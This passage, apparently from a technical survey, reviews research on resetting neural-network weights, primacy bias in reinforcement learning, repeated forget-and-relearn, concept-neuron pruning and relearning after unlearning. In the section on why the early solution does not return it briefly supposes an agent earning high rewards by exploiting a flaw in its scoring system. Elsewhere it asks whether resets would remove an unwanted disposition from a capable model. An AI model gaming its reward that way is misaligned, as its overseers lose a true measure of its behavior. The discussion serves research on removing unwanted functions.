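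DrQ keeps its first four layers through each reset. To test how much these layers could do without stored experience, Nikishin and colleagues emptied the replay buffer whenever they reset the last layers. Performance suffered badly, and they describe the result as learning almost from scratch. The early layers evidently could not restore the skill alone. The test does not rule out that they helped when the buffer was full, because an agent with random final layers and an empty buffer has to collect useful experience before any of its layers can speed up learning.

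SPR provides better evidence that surviving weights contribute. When Nikishin and colleagues reset its whole network and kept the buffer, it performed noticeably worse than when they reset only the last layer. Both versions had stored experience to learn from, so the difference suggests that the first four layers held something useful. They suspect that much of an Atari agent's knowledge lies in how it represents the screen, and that useful representations may be easier to relearn in the control tasks. The layer nearest the input was also the critical layer in the digit network described earlier.

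They also compared resetting DrQ's last layers to fresh random weights with restoring their original random weights, and the results were almost identical. In Zhang and colleagues' digit network, whether the network still worked had depended on this choice, but that test involved no retraining. With retraining, the reset layers can adapt to the others from either starting point. The result also shows that the original random weights did not cause the agents' difficulties.

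### Why the early solution does not return

Retraining restores the skill without the primacy bias, even though the buffer contains both early and later experience. This is probably because the bias came from how often and in what order the agent had trained on its experience.

SAC stores all of its transitions and samples them uniformly. By step T, the expected number of times it has trained on a transition from step i is roughly proportional to ln(T/i), because an older transition has been available for longer and was more likely to be sampled when the buffer was small. At step 200,000, this gives ln(200) = 5.3 for a transition from step 1,000 and ln(2) = 0.69 for one from step 100,000, so the agent is expected to have trained on the older transition nearly eight times as often. A network reset at step 200,000 starts again with every stored transition equally likely to appear in each batch.

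DrQ's buffer holds only the latest 100,000 transitions, and its longest runs lasted two million steps. For most of such a run, the buffer no longer held the earliest experience. Any effect that experience still had on the agent must have come through the weights or through the later experience that those weights had led the agent to collect.

The training method also matters, because these algorithms use recorded rewards to work out which actions are worth taking. A new network can therefore learn to behave better than the clumsy behavior in its buffer. In one task with rare rewards, a DrQ agent had stopped making progress even though about 2% of the attempts in its buffer had reached the goal. Agents with resets learned to do this task almost perfectly. A network trained to copy the old agent's actions would have been more likely to reproduce its mistakes. Nikishin and colleagues mention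 ITER, a 2021 method by Igl and colleagues that replaces the whole network and trains the new one by distillation from the old one, without a replay buffer. With ITER, the learned functions regrow from the old network's outputs.

This kind of reset can therefore remove habits that the recorded rewards don't support. If an agent had earned high rewards by exploiting a flaw in its scoring system, the buffer would contain those high-reward experiences, and even a completely new network would probably learn the exploit again. Removing the exploit would require changing the rewards or the data.

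### Overfitting or runaway estimates

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) dispute that overfitting is the main problem. They repeated the priming experiment on a simpler control task, using 1,000 random transitions and 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates. Rewards in this task lie between 0 and 1, and each step into the future reduces a reward's value by 1%, so no correct prediction can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. During priming, the critic's predictions grew far beyond this limit.

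The critic's predictions were wrong even for the situations and actions in the buffer. An overfitted critic should do well on those examples and fail on new ones. Hussing and colleagues conclude that the critic overestimates actions it has never seen, and that the optimizer's momentum, which carries earlier updates into later ones, then amplifies the error. When they kept the actor close to the recorded actions during priming, the predictions still diverged, but much less.

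They also found that primed agents could learn again, but often needed a very long time to unlearn the extreme predictions. Some agents got stuck, which may explain the permanent failure that Nikishin and colleagues observed. The predictions also sometimes diverged during ordinary training at 32 updates per step, and not only near the beginning.

Their remedy, a one-line code change, divides the output x of the critic's last hidden layer by its length ‖x‖, so that only the final layer can set the size of the predictions. With this change, an agent that had made 100,000 priming updates began learning immediately, without any reset.

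Nikishin and colleagues had seen some of the same symptoms. In one DrQ run, the predictions exploded and had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps. They report that resets solved such failures, but their explanation was broader. They also found that neither dropout (randomly switching off units during training) nor a penalty on large weights improved overall scores, whereas Hussing and colleagues found that both partly helped in their priming experiment.

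If Hussing and colleagues are right, many of these resets cleared a numerical fault rather than a learned habit, and the fault did not return because the new network had a much larger buffer to learn from. An unwanted disposition in a capable model would be different, because it would be part of a network that works well. The success of resets against primacy bias is therefore weak evidence that they would remove such a disposition.

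### More frequent and stronger resets

In 2023, D'Oro, Schwarzer and colleagues used resets to train agents with about ten times as many updates as usual (*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Breaking the Replay Ratio Barrier*). At higher replay ratios, meaning more updates per environment step, they reset the networks after fewer environment steps. The nnabla-rl library's version of their SAC variant resets the networks every 2.56 million updates by default, which is every 2.56 million steps at one update per step and every 80,000 steps at 32 updates per step.

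This variant resets all of the agent's networks. *Performance Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Sequential Experimental Design* (2025) compares the period after each reset to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from an existing dataset, except that the reset agent also keeps collecting experience.

For Atari, D'Oro and colleagues fully replaced the later layers and moved the early, convolutional layers 20% of the way toward random values, a form of shrink-and-perturb. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) found that moving the early layers 50% of the way worked better in their larger network. Their agent, BBF, scored above the human level on the 26 Atari games after about two hours of play per game, despite a reset every 40,000 updates. Even at 50%, the early layers keep half of each old weight, whereas SPR did worse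 when its whole network was reset.

BBF also adjusts its training to speed up regrowth. An agent can estimate the value of an action by adding up the actual rewards from the next n steps and predicting the rest. A larger n speeds up learning but makes the final estimates less accurate. After each reset, BBF starts with n = 10 and lowers it to 3 over the next 10,000 updates, so the network first relearns quickly and then refines its predictions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the resets as BBF's third most important component, after the larger network and the higher replay ratio.

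### Learning again without removing anything

A reset changes the agent's behavior at once, which makes it hard to tell whether a later improvement comes from better learning or from the new experience that the changed behavior produces. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, avoided this problem by leaving the old layers in place. They froze the last two layers of an Atari agent's network, h, and added two identical copies of a new random pair of layers, h₁ and h₂. The output became

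h(x) + h₁(x) − h₂(x)

Here x is the output of the earlier layers. Only h₁ and the earlier layers continue to train. At first h₁ and h₂ cancel exactly, so the agent behaves as it did before. As h₁ changes, it learns a correction to the frozen layers.

In the game Phoenix, where the untreated agent had stopped improving, plasticity injection doubled the final score. It made no difference in Assault, because the agent had reached a stage that required an action it had not needed before and had failed to explore it. Across 57 games, plasticity injection improved the overall score significantly, while resets, shrink-and-perturb and a wider network did not. Nikishin and colleagues attribute this advantage to the agent not having to relearn its skills from the buffer. The experiments used only three runs per game.

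An agent can therefore regain its ability to learn while everything it previously learned remains in the network, much as the rescaled classifiers in the previous section did. The agents improved even with the old layers' outputs frozen, so the obstacle seems to have been that those layers had become hard to train.

### The price of a reset

The temporary drop in performance is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous in a working robot. Nikishin and colleagues suggest extra training on the buffer before the agent acts again, or temporarily choosing actions from a mixture of its old and new behavior. *Sample-Efficient and Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning via Reset Deep Ensemble Agents* (2023) reports that combining resets with an ensemble of agents prevented the collapses in performance. It also reports that the ensemble solved a maze-like task called Fourroom, which agents with ordinary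 resets never learned, apparently because each reset destroyed their ability to use what they had found.

Resets also require enough stored experience for the agent to relearn the lost skills, which is a serious limitation for agents that cannot keep their past data. Hussing and colleagues consider it wasteful to discard all the learned weights when the aim is efficiency.

Other methods now offer many of the same benefits without this dependence. According to the survey *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), the CrossQ algorithm can make five updates per step without resets if it normalizes both its weights and its internal signals. Better training may also make high replay ratios unnecessary. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes SimbaV2, an agent that limits the growth of its weights and signals. SimbaV2 scored 0.848 across 57 control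 tasks with one update per step, while BRO, a strong competitor, scored 0.807 with eight.

### Returning a language model to an earlier version

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning or related methods that reward better answers. In *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for primacy bias in this setting, using a Llama model with 3 billion weights and DPO, a method that trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. One copy of the model trained 200 times on a single small batch of math problems before moving on to the rest of the data. It never caught up in math with a copy that trained normally.

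To counter this, they trained on each batch several times and moved some of the weights back toward their values from before this stage of training:

θ ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_init

At α = 1 nothing is reset, and at α = 0 the chosen weights return completely to their earlier values. By default, Liu and colleagues reset only the output projections, the matrices that pass on the results of each attention layer. The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of math problems.

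| α | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| 0.25 | 42.1 | 36.5 |
| 0.5 | 43.0 | 37.9 |
| 0.75 | 43.6 | 36.1 |
| 1 | 41.7 | 36.1 |

Before this training, the model scored 37.7% on GSM8K and 35.1% on MATH. Fully resetting the output projections thus left little of the improvement, even though the other weights kept their training. A moderate reset beat no reset by only one or two points. Resetting all layers was worse, at 37.8% on GSM8K. Because the model retrained on each batch after every reset, these scores can't show how much of its skill survived and how much it relearned.

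In this reset, unlike the earlier ones, θ_init is already a capable language model. Moving back toward it can weaken what the latest stage of training added, but it would also strengthen anything unwanted that the model learned earlier and later training suppressed.

Some developers use the word "reset" for nearly the opposite operation. Reinforcement learning of language models usually involves a reference model, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes as a frozen copy of the model, typically made just before this stage begins. A penalty discourages the trained model from assigning answers very different probabilities than the reference does. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a model suddenly got worse at programming problems during a long training run, and in other runs progress stalled while the distance from the reference jumped. The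 developers then updated the reference and cleared the optimizer's memory, which let training continue.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) explains why replacing the reference model with the latest model can help. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model limits improvement, while a weak one lets the trained model stop producing good answers that the original could still find. If the reference is updated periodically, each stage stays close to the last, and the model can keep improving without losing those answers, provided that each stage is accurate enough. Updating the reference doesn't change the trained model's weights, so it removes nothing the model has learned. If training had already introduced an unwanted disposition, the new reference would have it too, and the penalty would then tend to preserve it.

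## Repeated forgetting and relearning in supervised training

In supervised training, researchers can reset a network repeatedly while keeping the dataset fixed. This makes it easier to see which functions last than in reinforcement learning, where an agent may also be reset many times in one run but its data change between resets. Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022) call this procedure forget-and-relearn in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*. It alternates a forgetting step, which damages a trained network, with a relearning step, which trains it again on the same task.

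Their definition requires forgetting to lower accuracy on the training data, so that there is something to relearn, but also to leave some information about the data in the network. A full reset does not qualify because it removes all of that information. Shrinking the weights of a ReLU network without biases does not qualify either, because the network's answers stay the same and its accuracy does not fall.

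They hypothesize that repeated relearning strengthens features that are useful under the many conditions the resets create, while other features fade. They argue that several existing training methods work because the forgetting step happens to remove more undesirable than desirable information.

### Selection over many rounds

The argument has four steps:

1. A reset weakens or removes several functions at once.
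2. During retraining, a function returns if the surviving weights make it easy to rebuild or if the data reward it.
3. A function that fails to return has little left in the weights to help it in the next round.
4. Repeating the cycle therefore filters functions by how easily the network relearns them.

Suppose a network has two functions. One lowers the training loss and returns after a reset with probability 0.95. The other is incidental, meaning that it neither lowers nor raises the loss, and it returns with probability 0.6. These numbers are illustrative. If the rounds of resetting and retraining are independent, and a function that fails to return in one round never returns later, the probability that a function remains after n rounds is its return probability raised to the power n.

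| Rounds | Rewarded function | Incidental function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.006 |

After one round, an experimenter would probably find both functions and might conclude that resets don't work. After five rounds, the rewarded function is about ten times as likely to remain as the incidental one.

The calculation underestimates how likely the network is to have the rewarded function after five rounds. If the network can learn the function from scratch using the data, losing it in one round doesn't matter much, because the network can relearn it in the next. The probability that the network has the function after five rounds would then be close to 0.95.

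This estimate may greatly overstate how often the resets remove the incidental function. Suppose 0.6 is an average over many networks, and in 60% of them the function sits in weights that the reset never touches. The function would then return every time in those networks and never in the other 40%, so after five rounds it would still be present in 60% of networks. Choosing different weights each time makes this less likely. If every round resets a fresh random 20% of the weights, each weight has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of going through all five rounds without being reset, whereas 80% of the weights are never reset if every round uses the same 20%.

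An unwanted disposition that helps a model score well in training also counts as rewarded, so each round would select for it.

### Knowledge evolution

Taha, Shrivastava and Davis (2021), in *Knowledge Evolution in Neural Networks*, reset the same weights each time they retrain a network. Before training, they divide the network into two parts, which they call the fit-hypothesis and the reset-hypothesis. They train the whole network for 200 epochs, give the reset-hypothesis fresh random values, and train the whole network again on the same images. They call each round of training a generation and run up to 100 generations.

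Taha and colleagues tested the method on small datasets, including Flower-102, which has only 1,020 training images for 102 kinds of flower. A ResNet18's accuracy rose from 52.6% in the first generation to 74.6% in the hundredth. When they ran only the kept part, about a quarter of the weights, it scored 0.37% after the first generation, which is no better than guessing, and 74.6% after the hundredth, the same as the whole network.

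So the ability to recognize flowers had moved into the weights that survived each reset. In a similar experiment with pictures of birds, the average size of the weights grew over the generations in the kept part and shrank in the reset part. We should expect this if training builds on whichever part starts closer to a solution. The generations are therefore not independent, because each one makes the function rely less on the weights that the next will reset. An unwanted function that training rewarded would presumably move the same way, and later resets would do little damage to it.

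The gain in accuracy is less convincing, because a hundred generations amount to 20,000 epochs of training and the first-generation network used for comparison had only 200. Taha and colleagues included one control with repeated training, in which each generation was a new network that learned partly from the previous network's outputs. In a different training setup, this control scored 48.5% on Flower-102 after ten generations, the same as a single ordinary network, while knowledge evolution reached 56.2%. The surviving weights evidently held information that the outputs did not. But because each network in the control started untrained, it doesn't show what one long training run could achieve. When Zhou, Vani and colleagues trained ordinary networks for as long as all the generations combined, those networks did better than knowledge evolution.

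### Resetting the later layers

Zhou, Vani and colleagues then used a more deliberate rule for choosing which weights to reset. Other researchers had found that networks tend to settle their predictions for difficult examples in later layers, so in each round Zhou and colleagues reset every layer beyond a chosen depth to new random values. On small image datasets, this beat both knowledge evolution and ordinary training of the same length, but it brought no gain on the larger CIFAR datasets.

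Maini and colleagues' results with false labels cast doubt on this reason for choosing later layers. However, they retrained only the reset layer, while Zhou, Vani and colleagues retrained the whole network, so the early layers could also change.

In *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021) keep the lowest block of layers, reinitialize everything above it with new random values, and retrain the whole network. In later rounds they keep the lowest two blocks, then three, and so on. They also scale the kept weights back to their initial size and add a step that normalizes the output of the last kept block.

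An artificial task shows what such resets might filter out. Each example has 128 numbers. The first three encode its class, one of eight, and the other 125 are random noise. With only 256 training examples, a network can fit the data perfectly by using accidental patterns in the noise that are useless on new examples. All networks trained for 1,800 steps in total and fitted the training examples perfectly.

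| Weights given fresh values in each round | Accuracy on new examples (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.7 |
| The smallest weights | 53.4 |
| The same random subset each time | 66.1 |
| The last layers | 68.6 |
| Layers above a rising boundary | 72.3 |
| A different random subset each time | 72.9 |

Guessing would score 12.5%. The results agree with the selection argument that the three informative numbers help whatever the fresh weights are, while an accidental pattern may help only with particular weights. Resetting a different subset each time also worked better than resetting the same one, although Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that resetting a fixed subset tended to work better on real images.

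Their appendix suggests a simpler explanation for much of the benefit. They made the task harder by halving the informative numbers, and added a penalty on large weights. With the best penalty for each method, ordinary training scored 77% and layer-by-layer resets scored 86%. Scaling the weights back to their initial size between rounds, without resetting any, scored 89%. So in this task, a network could discard the accidental patterns without resetting any weights to random values.

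When Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained a VGG16 network on the photographs in CIFAR10, repeating the scaling and normalization without resets left accuracy at about 66%, while adding resets raised it to about 75%. The network could also fit the training images much faster in later rounds than in the first, so the kept layers produced savings. But in a version of VGG16 without normalization layers, freezing the kept layers worked only until about the fifth round, when accuracy on the training images fell from 100% to 1%. Retraining the whole network avoided this collapse.

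### Comparison with well-tuned training

All of these networks might have been poorly trained. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, trained over 15,000 image classifiers to test this. They divided a fixed number of epochs into stages with a reset between stages, so that networks with resets took no more training steps than networks without them. Then they added standard techniques one at a time: data augmentation (random changes to the training images), a schedule that gradually lowers the learning rate, and weight decay.

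The table gives a ResNet18's accuracy in percent. In the last column, every stage began with a completely new network, trained partly on the outputs of the previous one.

| Data | Training techniques | No resets | Shrink-and-perturb | Layer-by-layer resets | New network each stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 83.8 | 88.8 | 87.6 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation | 92.5 | 93.1 | 92.6 | 92.6 |
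| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation and schedule | 92.8 | 94.1 | 93.4 | 92.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | All three | 95.0 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 55.5 | 63.1 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | All three | 77.9 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.2 |

Without the other techniques, shrink-and-perturb and layer-by-layer resets raised accuracy by about four to eight points, while starting a new network at each stage raised it by less than one. With all three techniques, no kind of reset helped. Between 5 and 20 stages usually worked best without the other techniques, but with all three, accuracy fell steadily as the number of stages increased. In a preliminary test on ImageNet, shrink-and-perturb similarly raised accuracy from 59.1% to 63.7% without augmentation and lowered it from 70.8% to 69.7% with all three techniques.

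Zaidi and colleagues suspect that shrink-and-perturb and weight decay overlap because both keep the weights small. In their well-tuned networks, even the warm-start problem that led Ash and Adams to invent shrink-and-perturb largely disappeared. The one remaining benefit of resets was that they made accuracy less sensitive to a poor choice of learning rate or weight decay.

These results weaken the claim that forget-and-relearn produces better features than other training can. They have less bearing on the selection argument, which is about which functions disappear, because a network can lose an incidental function over many rounds without becoming more accurate.

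### False labels

Experiments with mislabelled images come closer to testing what disappears after a reset. When Zaidi and colleagues gave 20% or 40% of the training images random labels, resets improved accuracy on correctly labelled test images even with all three standard techniques in use. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, with 40% random labels, shrink-and-perturb combined with training on the previous stage's outputs raised accuracy by more than 15 points.

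The suggested explanation is that networks learn correct labels early and memorize false ones late. Each reset interrupts the network before it has firmly memorized the false labels, and the network then relearns the easier, correct ones first. Simply training for fewer epochs did not close the gap, so the resets did more than shorten the training.

The retraining data included the false labels, so training pushed the network to fit them as much as the correct ones. If the network lost them, it was because they were hard to relearn. Repeated forgetting and relearning therefore doesn't separate good functions from bad ones, and an unwanted function that is simple and fits the data should easily survive it. The evidence is indirect, since Zaidi and colleagues infer the loss of false labels from better test accuracy.

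### Languages that networks invent

Zhou, Vani and colleagues also tested forget-and-relearn on networks that develop their own language in a Lewis game. One network, the sender, sees an object and sends a string of symbols to another, the receiver, which uses the message to pick out the object from several candidates. Training rewards both networks when the receiver chooses correctly.

Any code that gives each object its own message would succeed. With eight colors and eight shapes, a code of arbitrary messages requires learning 64 associations, while a compositional code, with one symbol for the color and another for the shape, requires only 16. Both codes earn the same reward, so ordinary training does little to favor the compositional one. When the researchers repeatedly reset some of the weights in both networks, the languages became more compositional. This is a clearer example of selection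 by ease of relearning than image classification is, because the reward doesn't favor the compositional code.

The idea of repeated forgetting and relearning comes from iterated learning, a model of how languages change as each generation teaches the next. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) describes the version used with neural networks, in which a newly initialized agent imitates the previous agent's language and then trains on a task. The new agent inherits no weights, so it can learn the previous agent's language only from examples.

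Small learning biases can build up over such a chain. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) reviews a 2021 experiment by Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik with 300 generations of ten small networks each. The networks learned quantifiers, which are words like "some" and "most". Individual networks learned monotone quantifiers more easily. "At least three" is monotone because, if it is true of a group, it stays true when the group grows, unlike "exactly three". The chains started with random quantifiers, and transmission from generation to generation amplified the bias toward monotone ones.

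A function can also be lost by chance when a new network learns only from a sample of the old one's outputs. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) treats this as genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies between generations, plus a bias that each learner adds. Rare behaviors are the most likely to be lost. If a behavior appears in one output per thousand, a sample of 1,000 outputs will miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Retraining on a model's own outputs may therefore remove a rare behavior that would be easy to relearn, but it is just as likely to remove rare useful knowledge.

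### Language models

In *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied repeated resets to a language model, citing work by Zhou, Vani and colleagues as a precedent. During the model's initial training, they periodically reset its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, so the other layers had to work with embeddings that repeatedly started over. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Selective Forgetting Can Help AI Learn Better* (2024), the resulting model could learn new languages faster and more easily.

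This fits the hypothesis, because what lasted in the other layers was useful with more than one set of embeddings. But the researchers wanted to make the model adaptable, and faster learning of a new language doesn't show that any incidental function disappeared.

The selection argument also assumes that an incidental function's chance of returning stays the same in every round. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect that chance to fall. Models learned an artificial grammar and then trained on data with some of its rules deleted. The longer this second phase lasted, the longer the models took to relearn the deleted rules. For rules at the lowest level of the grammar, relearning eventually took longer than learning from scratch. The experiment involved no resets, but each round of forget-and-relearn includes a similar period of training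 without the incidental function. If the function's probability of returning fell from 0.6 in the first round to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in the next four, its chance of surviving all five would be 0.7%, compared with 8% if the probability stayed at 0.6.

A direct test could plant one rewarded and one incidental function in a language model and check for both after every round. The test would need repeated measurements, because abilities also come and go in ordinary training. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, tracked a model with 1.5 billion weights through reinforcement learning on math problems. The model solved 76.7% of the problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, at one or more checkpoints, but only 30% at the final one. Some of the difference is probably luck, since a model is more likely to solve a problem at least once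 if it gets many attempts. Even so, a function missing at one checkpoint may return at the next without any reset.

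## Removing concept neurons from a language model and retraining it

A function that grows back may use the same weights as before or different ones. Deleting the original neurons rules out the same weights. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Barez and Cohen (2024) gave the first demonstration in language models of a function growing back after its neurons were deleted. They deleted the neurons that responded most to place names, retrained the models, and looked for the neurons that responded to place names afterwards.

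### Finding and pruning the neurons

Lo and colleagues used DistilBERT (66 million weights), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. They give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion weights, but their results list only 12 layers, which matches the smallest version of GPT-2, a much smaller model. They first trained each model for three epochs to recognize the names of people, places, organizations and other things in news text.

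To find the neurons for a concept, the researchers ran the model on sentences in which each word had a label such as "location". They compared each neuron's average activation on place names with its average on all other words, and ranked the neurons by the size of the difference. For example, a neuron that averages 0.9 on place names and 0.2 on other words has a difference of 0.7. They then set the weights of the top-ranked half of the model's neurons to zero.

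Removing half of all neurons is a lot for one concept, and the damage went well beyond place names. The table gives F1 scores for all kinds of names, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, place neurons pruned | DistilGPT2, random neurons pruned |
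|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After pruning | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

The researchers retrained on the same task and data as before, including the labelled place names. DistilBERT regained most of its score within two epochs. In one run, its score on place names alone fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and was back at 0.941 after two epochs. The result was nearly the same when the researchers pruned the neurons for person names instead.

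DistilGPT2 is a much weaker case, because pruning its place neurons lowered the score by only 0.05, while pruning a random half lowered it by 0.22. The model evidently depended less on the highly ranked neurons than on the others, so it kept most of its skill after concept pruning. Lo and colleagues take the slower recovery after random pruning as a sign that rapid recovery is specific to concept neurons. A simpler explanation is that the model had less to recover after concept pruning. They report no random pruning for DistilBERT, so losing any half of its neurons could cause the same collapse.

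Some compensation requires no retraining. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when one attention layer of a language model was switched off, another layer compensated immediately. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this self-repair is common in later layers but incomplete. A score measured right after pruning already includes this effect, so any later rise comes from changes in the weights.

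### Where the concept went

After retraining, Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons again. The next table shows how DistilBERT's highly ranked neurons were distributed across its layers, with layer 0 as the input. Each column adds up to about 100%.

| Layer | Before pruning (%) | After pruning and retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 9 |
| 1 | 11 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 11 | 16 |
| 4 | 14 | 20 |
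| 5 | 19 | 16 |
| 6 | 22 | 9 |

In one model, the largest share moved from the last layer to layer 4. Lo and colleagues conclude that a pruned concept moves to earlier layers, but the results from their other two models give this little support. In GPT-2, the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, and the rest of the distribution became more even.

The figures for DistilGPT2 contradict each other. In one table, 25.8% of the unpruned model's highly ranked neurons are in the last layer, and the share falls to 7.8% after pruning and retraining. In the table for the random-pruning experiment, the unpruned model's share is only 7.0%, and the "before" column is within one percentage point of the first table's "after" column at every layer. The first table's columns may be swapped, in which case the concept moved toward the last layer.

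The ranking is also relative, so with the old top half gone, other neurons take the highest places even if they respond to place names no more strongly than before. Individual neurons give more direct evidence of change. One neuron in layer 5 of DistilBERT originally responded most to "1970", "Bronze", "Administrative", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top five were "Palestinian", "Maltese", "Egyptian", "Venezuelan" and "Damascus". After eight epochs, "Bronze" was back among them, so the neuron had taken on the new concept without entirely losing the old one.

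Lo and colleagues suggest that the neurons that relearned the concept were primed to do so because they already responded to something similar. To test this, they compared the meanings of each neuron's top five words before the removal and after retraining. Many neurons that ranked high after retraining had kept similar words, but the scores varied widely, and the researchers caution against drawing a definite link. The averages for person names are evidence against the idea, since similarity was lowest in the last two layers (0.107 and 0.043), which were among the layers most sensitive to person names after retraining.

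### Regrowth in the original place

There seems to be no published replication of the pruning experiment in a larger model. The closest follow-up, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili, 2025), used the 12-layer GPT-2 again, and the function returned to its original location. The study examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". Earlier research had traced this skill to particular attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one word to another. Some of these heads copy the name that appears only once, here "Rebecca".

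Chhabra and colleagues trained the model on sentences with wrong endings, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five epochs, the average score of the right name minus that of the repeated name had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, and the copying heads favored the repeated name. When the researchers retrained the model on correct sentences, it recovered within a few epochs, and the same heads went back to copying the right name, more strongly than before.

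The results of the two experiments are consistent if a function returns to its old place whenever that place still exists. Bad training had changed the heads but left them in the model, and restoring them was probably easier than building the skill elsewhere. Lo and colleagues had removed the original neurons, so the function could not return to them. An unwanted function might return to a layer after a partial reset, since the layer can learn again, but neither study tested this.

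Research on larger models shows why a new ranking is weak evidence of relocation. *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent* (Kum, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked for the weights that matter for programming in three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The researchers scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient on code, and left out those that also scored high on ordinary text. Setting at most 0.5% of the weights to zero reduced all three models' scores on a programming test to zero. The largest model had scored 62.8% before, and it still scored 59.8% when the same number of other weights of similar size were removed instead. Removing the selected weights also lowered that model's score on grade-school math from 81.5% to 18.0%, so they were not purely for programming.

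Kum and colleagues then made compressed or differently fine-tuned versions of the models and repeated the search. The search selected a substantially different set of weights, yet zeroing the original set still eliminated programming ability in almost every case, so the ranking of the weights had changed much more than the location of the function. The team did not retrain the models after zeroing the weights, so the study gives no evidence about regrowth.

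The retrained model must have used the surviving neurons to recognize places, but some of them may have already contributed to this before the pruning. Lo and colleagues could have tested this by pruning the newly top-ranked neurons from both the retrained and original models and comparing the damage.

A search for concept neurons can also miss part of a concept. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026), switching off the 23 neurons identified for "Van Gogh" in an image generator removed his style, but the generator still drew dogs after all 14 neurons identified for "dog" were switched off.

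How much knowledge a model recovers depends partly on how researchers choose the weights to edit. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared ways of choosing which parts of a language model to edit so that it forgets facts about sports. When the researchers chose parts by tracing their effect on the output, retraining on some of the forgotten facts recovered as much as 63% of the lost information. When they chose the parts that look up the facts, retraining recovered about 20%. Researchers can also confine knowledge to chosen weights from the start, as Maini and colleagues did with memorized labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies this idea to language models and reports that removing the knowledge then withstands hostile fine-tuning better than unlearning after training does.

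### An erased concept in readable weights

In a language model, it is hard to tell what any weight contributes to a concept. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* avoids this problem by using networks with two layers of weights, small enough to read directly. Each network receives a list of true-or-false inputs and should output "yes" if at least one of several clauses holds. Each clause represents a concept. In a task with 16 inputs and four clauses, for example, one clause might require inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true.

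After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer. Some neurons have large positive weights on the inputs of a particular clause and push the answer toward "yes". Others push toward "no" when the true inputs don't complete any clause.

The researchers erased a clause in three ways. Gradient ascent changes the network's weights to increase the loss on examples of that clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracts the weight changes from the original. In distillation, a student network with random initial weights learns to imitate the original on data that leave out the clause. The researchers tuned each method on one formula until the network detected no examples of the target clause but still recognized the other clauses.

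They then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs. The table gives the median number of epochs before a network again detected 80% of the target examples, and the percentage of runs that never did.

| Erasure method | Retrained on target clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% never) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never) |
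| Distillation | 17 | 100% never | 100% never |

Many networks recovered the clause from examples that never satisfied it. The first two methods had barely changed the weight pattern that encoded the clause, while the distilled student had developed an unrelated pattern. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes a similar problem in language models. Unlearning can train neurons to suppress knowledge the model still holds, and later retraining brings that knowledge back.

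One weakness of the 80% criterion is that a network will also detect more target examples if it simply answers "yes" more often. The researchers measured false alarms too, but left them out of their recovery tables. More frequent "yes" answers are less likely to explain the recovery, since the same retraining on other clauses did not bring the distilled student to 80% in any run.

### Two explanations for the recovery

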